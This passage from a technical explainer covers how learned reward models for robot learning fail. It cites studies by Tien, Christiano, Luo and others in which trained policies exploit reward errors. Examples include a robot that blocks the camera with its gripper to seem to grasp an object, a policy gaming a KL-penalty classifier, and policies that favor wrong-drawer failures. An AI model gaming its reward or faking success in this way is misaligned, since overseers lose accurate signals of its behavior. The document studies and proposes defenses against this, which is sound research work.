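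Making the reward network larger steadily improved performance only in the feeding task with the largest data set. In Reacher, performance rose at first, then fell below that of the smallest network.

Leaving a relevant feature out of the reward network's input did the most damage. Without the food's position, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so only the reward needed it. For RAPL, this means that a camera view sufficient for controlling the robot may not be sufficient for evaluating its behavior.

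A feature can also be present in the inputs but too complicated to learn. Scratching requires contact at the right place, movement from the previous point of contact and limited force. The reward network had inputs for all three, but it succeeded only when the researchers added one that directly recorded whether a scratch had happened.

Errors in the comparisons made policies worse without lowering the reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons. In some cases, a reward with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

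### Measuring the move away from the ranked data

Tien and colleagues also measured how much the situations the new policy produced differed from those in the recordings. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two and used its outputs to estimate the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. In the feeding task, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward network's input included every relevant feature and 45.7 when it left out the food. In the itch-scratching task, it was 8.6 with the added scratch feature and 15.6 without it.

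A policy's divergence from the recordings does not reliably show whether it is exploiting errors in the reward. In the feeding task, removing the distractors raised the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0, although performance hardly changed. Divergence can also rise because the policy has become better than the recordings.

The researchers then compared learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on the situations chosen for the comparison. With situations from the recordings, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). With situations from policy training, it was farther away (0.707 against 0.598), so choosing between the networks based on the recordings would have favored the one that was less accurate during policy training.

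### When the camera misleads the person

The reward can also be wrong because the person's answers are wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of Christiano and colleagues' work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and notes that people were watching from a single viewpoint.

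Held-out comparisons would not have revealed this error, because the same people would have misjudged those clips too, and more answers would have reinforced it. The researchers instead drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge, which required no extra feedback. An owner ranking RAPL's videos could film from a second angle, though each ranking would then take longer. The encoder would also need that view, since it can't learn a difference that its own images don't show.

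### What a transport reward prevents

Tian and colleagues report no exploitation of RAPL's own reward, and their simulated policies succeeded about as often as those trained on the ground-truth reward. The form of the reward may have helped. A transport reward can't rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when every frame of the robot's video matches an expert frame, whereas the reward in the spinning example has no upper limit and always increases with speed. Spinning wildly or moving the spoon behind the head departs from the expert's behavior, so it lowers the transport reward if the encoder registers the difference.

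Equal frame weights also stop a robot from scoring well by freezing in one well-matched pose, whereas a reward based on a goal image could give that pose a high score at every step.

Optimal transport ignores the order of frames, so a robot can open a drawer, push it half shut and still get a perfect score. When each episode is scored against the closest expert video, training can settle on whichever video is easiest to match, so one flawed video could guide every episode. Logging which video each episode matches would reveal this and requires no extra human feedback.

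The third weakness is any distractor that the encoder still registers and the robot can control. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, the blocks' position and the gripper's position multiplied by w. In the expert video, the blocks and gripper move together through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. With squared distances, three imperfect behaviors have these transport costs:

| Behavior | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
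|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 4.38 | 17.50 |
| Pushes the blocks halfway | 1.09 | 4.38 |
| Makes the whole movement without touching the blocks | 3.50 | 3.50 |

When w is 0.5, pushing the blocks halfway gets a higher reward than making the pushing motion with an empty gripper. When w is above about 1.7, the order reverses. A complete push still has the lowest cost, zero, but a policy that can't yet push the blocks all the way gets a higher reward by leaving them behind, and training may stop at that behavior. Verghese and Atkeson's robot did something similar when VIP gave it a higher reward for pulling back from a microwave whose handle it had missed.

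### General reward models reward the wrong object

Several groups have trained one reward model for many tasks. Such a model takes a video and a written instruction and outputs a score, so the owner doesn't have to rank anything. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 models that take in images and text on 2,831 robot recordings, each with a human-checked score from 1 to 5. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, had the smallest average error, 0.665 points. They then trained a real arm with different rewards and ran each final policy 20 times per task:

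| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's verdict on each attempt | 75% | 90% |

The 25-point gap between RoboReward and the person on the first task is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, but *Robometer* suggests it may be real. In its tests, a smaller RoboReward model often gave the top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. After training on a real arm, success reached 55% with that model's reward and 85% with Robometer's.

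Robometer had the same fault. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed and opened the upper drawer further (the wrong-drawer rate). Training on Robometer's reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on RoboReward 8B's reward raised them by 5.9 and 11.6 points. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

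In 120 attempts per method on a physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's reward and 10.0% after training on task completion.

The formula behind DPO, in which the best policy multiplies the probability of each behavior by exp(r/β), explains the result. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average reward, β = 0.5 would multiply the three groups' probabilities by 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43. After rescaling to total 100%, successes rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, close to the 27% and 25% that Luo and colleagues measured. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even when the reward ranks the right drawer higher, as long as they score above the average attempt.

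Overall accuracy hides the problem. The reward scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. The overall figure stayed high because wrong-drawer failures made up only about a sixth of all failures, and the others were easier to tell from successes.

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. This result and Luo and colleagues' can both be true. Lee and colleagues compared versions of a model at different stages of training, so their accuracy varied widely, and they measured only success. Luo and colleagues' policies also succeeded more often, but they did worse on a kind of failure that a success rate doesn't measure.

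### Signs that training has gone wrong

The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting errors in the reward is that the learned reward keeps rising while people's ratings of the robot's videos stall or fall. Tian and colleagues saw this with direct prediction, whose reward was high while true success was near zero. A score far above any in the ranked videos is also suspicious. With a transport reward, an owner can score each expert video against the other expert videos to find the normal range, then watch any robot video that scores better than that range.

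Luo and colleagues' result means that graders should record what went wrong as well as whether the task succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one kind of failure from 14% to 25%, they would need to grade about 200 videos before training and 200 after. That would take more than five hours at the pace of Tian and colleagues' rankings, about 75 videos an hour.

### Ranking new videos during training

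Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of the current policy throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, performance was poor. On Pong, a video version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. They concluded that feedback generally has to continue while the policy trains. Their simulated robot tasks needed about 700 comparisons, which took people 35 to 60 minutes to answer. The researchers asked fewer questions as training went on.

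The same remedy failed for Tien and colleagues. They took ten recordings from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, updated the reward and policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward's test accuracy stayed high, but the policy still performed badly. Even with their smallest original set, which had 40 recordings, the 50 rounds would have required at least 22,000 new comparisons, or 18 hours of human time at three seconds each.

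The difference may come from how the reward was first trained. Christiano and colleagues trained it on clips from every stage of learning, while Tien and colleagues began with a reward already fitted to a fixed data set, so the new comparisons had to undo what that reward had learned. No experiment has tested this explanation.

For RAPL, the owner could rank a video of the policy exploiting the reward below a video of a clumsy but genuine attempt, with an expert video at the top. The current encoder ranks these three videos incorrectly, so training on them would change it more than training on a random triplet. Each ranking takes about two and a half minutes, and retraining the encoder changes the reward, so any stored rewards have to be recomputed. New rankings still can't make the reward sensitive to the order of frames.

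### Staying close, averaging and stopping early

DPO already keeps the policy near its starting point, which requires no extra feedback. This limits both the damage and the benefit. In the drawer calculation, doubling β to 1 reduces wrong-drawer failures from 23% to 18%, but also reduces successes from 30% to 23%. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed the increase.

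How the distance is measured also matters. Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on their classifier's estimate of the KL divergence. The policy exploited the classifier as well, and performance got worse. They had trained the classifier in advance and never updated it, so the policy could find situations that the classifier misjudged.

An *ensemble* trains several reward networks on the same answers and combines their scores, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues averaged three networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most, though in some tasks choosing questions this way made performance worse. RAPL could use several linear layers without more feedback, but they would share one frozen network and one set of rankings, so they would probably make some of the same errors. In the drawer experiment, Robometer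 and RoboReward 8B each scored the wrong drawer about as highly as the right one on average, so combining them would not have helped.

Stopping early works if true success rises and then falls. In some of Luo and colleagues' more aggressive training runs, wrong-object failures took over and success dropped, so an earlier version of the policy would have been better. Their main experiments had no such earlier version. For one starting policy, both successes and wrong-drawer failures had risen by the first checkpoint they evaluated. Finding when to stop also requires people to grade videos during training. Grading twenty videos at each of ten checkpoints takes nearly three hours and is enough to notice a fall in success from 70% to 40%, but not a fall to 55%.

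### Checking or changing the reward

Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy before training, sorting its attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and comparing the average reward of each group. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace, training will probably produce more of them. The prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training. Wrong-object attempts rose from 20% to 69% in one block-stacking setup where they had predicted an increase, and fell from 18% to zero in two where they had not.

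The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Watching 120 videos would take an owner about an hour and a half. But the check covers only failures that the starting policy already makes, so if that policy never spins its arm, the check won't reveal that the reward favors spinning.

Adding failures to the reward's training data can also help, and some methods create them from existing videos of successes. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cuts a successful video at a random moment and plays the last frames before the cut backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup seems to drop it again. The reward model learns to lower its score over the reversed frames. Lee and colleagues shortened successful videos and paired others with instructions that the robot had not followed. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model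 rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Zhang and colleagues still had a person mark each success while the robot practiced. They argue that this adds little work, because someone has to reset the scene anyway.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without any human answers. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the video again and scored the new version, so opening the wrong drawer earned nothing. In the flagged stacking setup, success rose from 19% to 82% with no wrong-object stacks, and on the physical arm the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8% instead of 24.2%. This repair would be a poor choice for RAPL's clutter task, where the person wants the cubes left alone, because putting the cubes back before scoring would hide that they had been disturbed.
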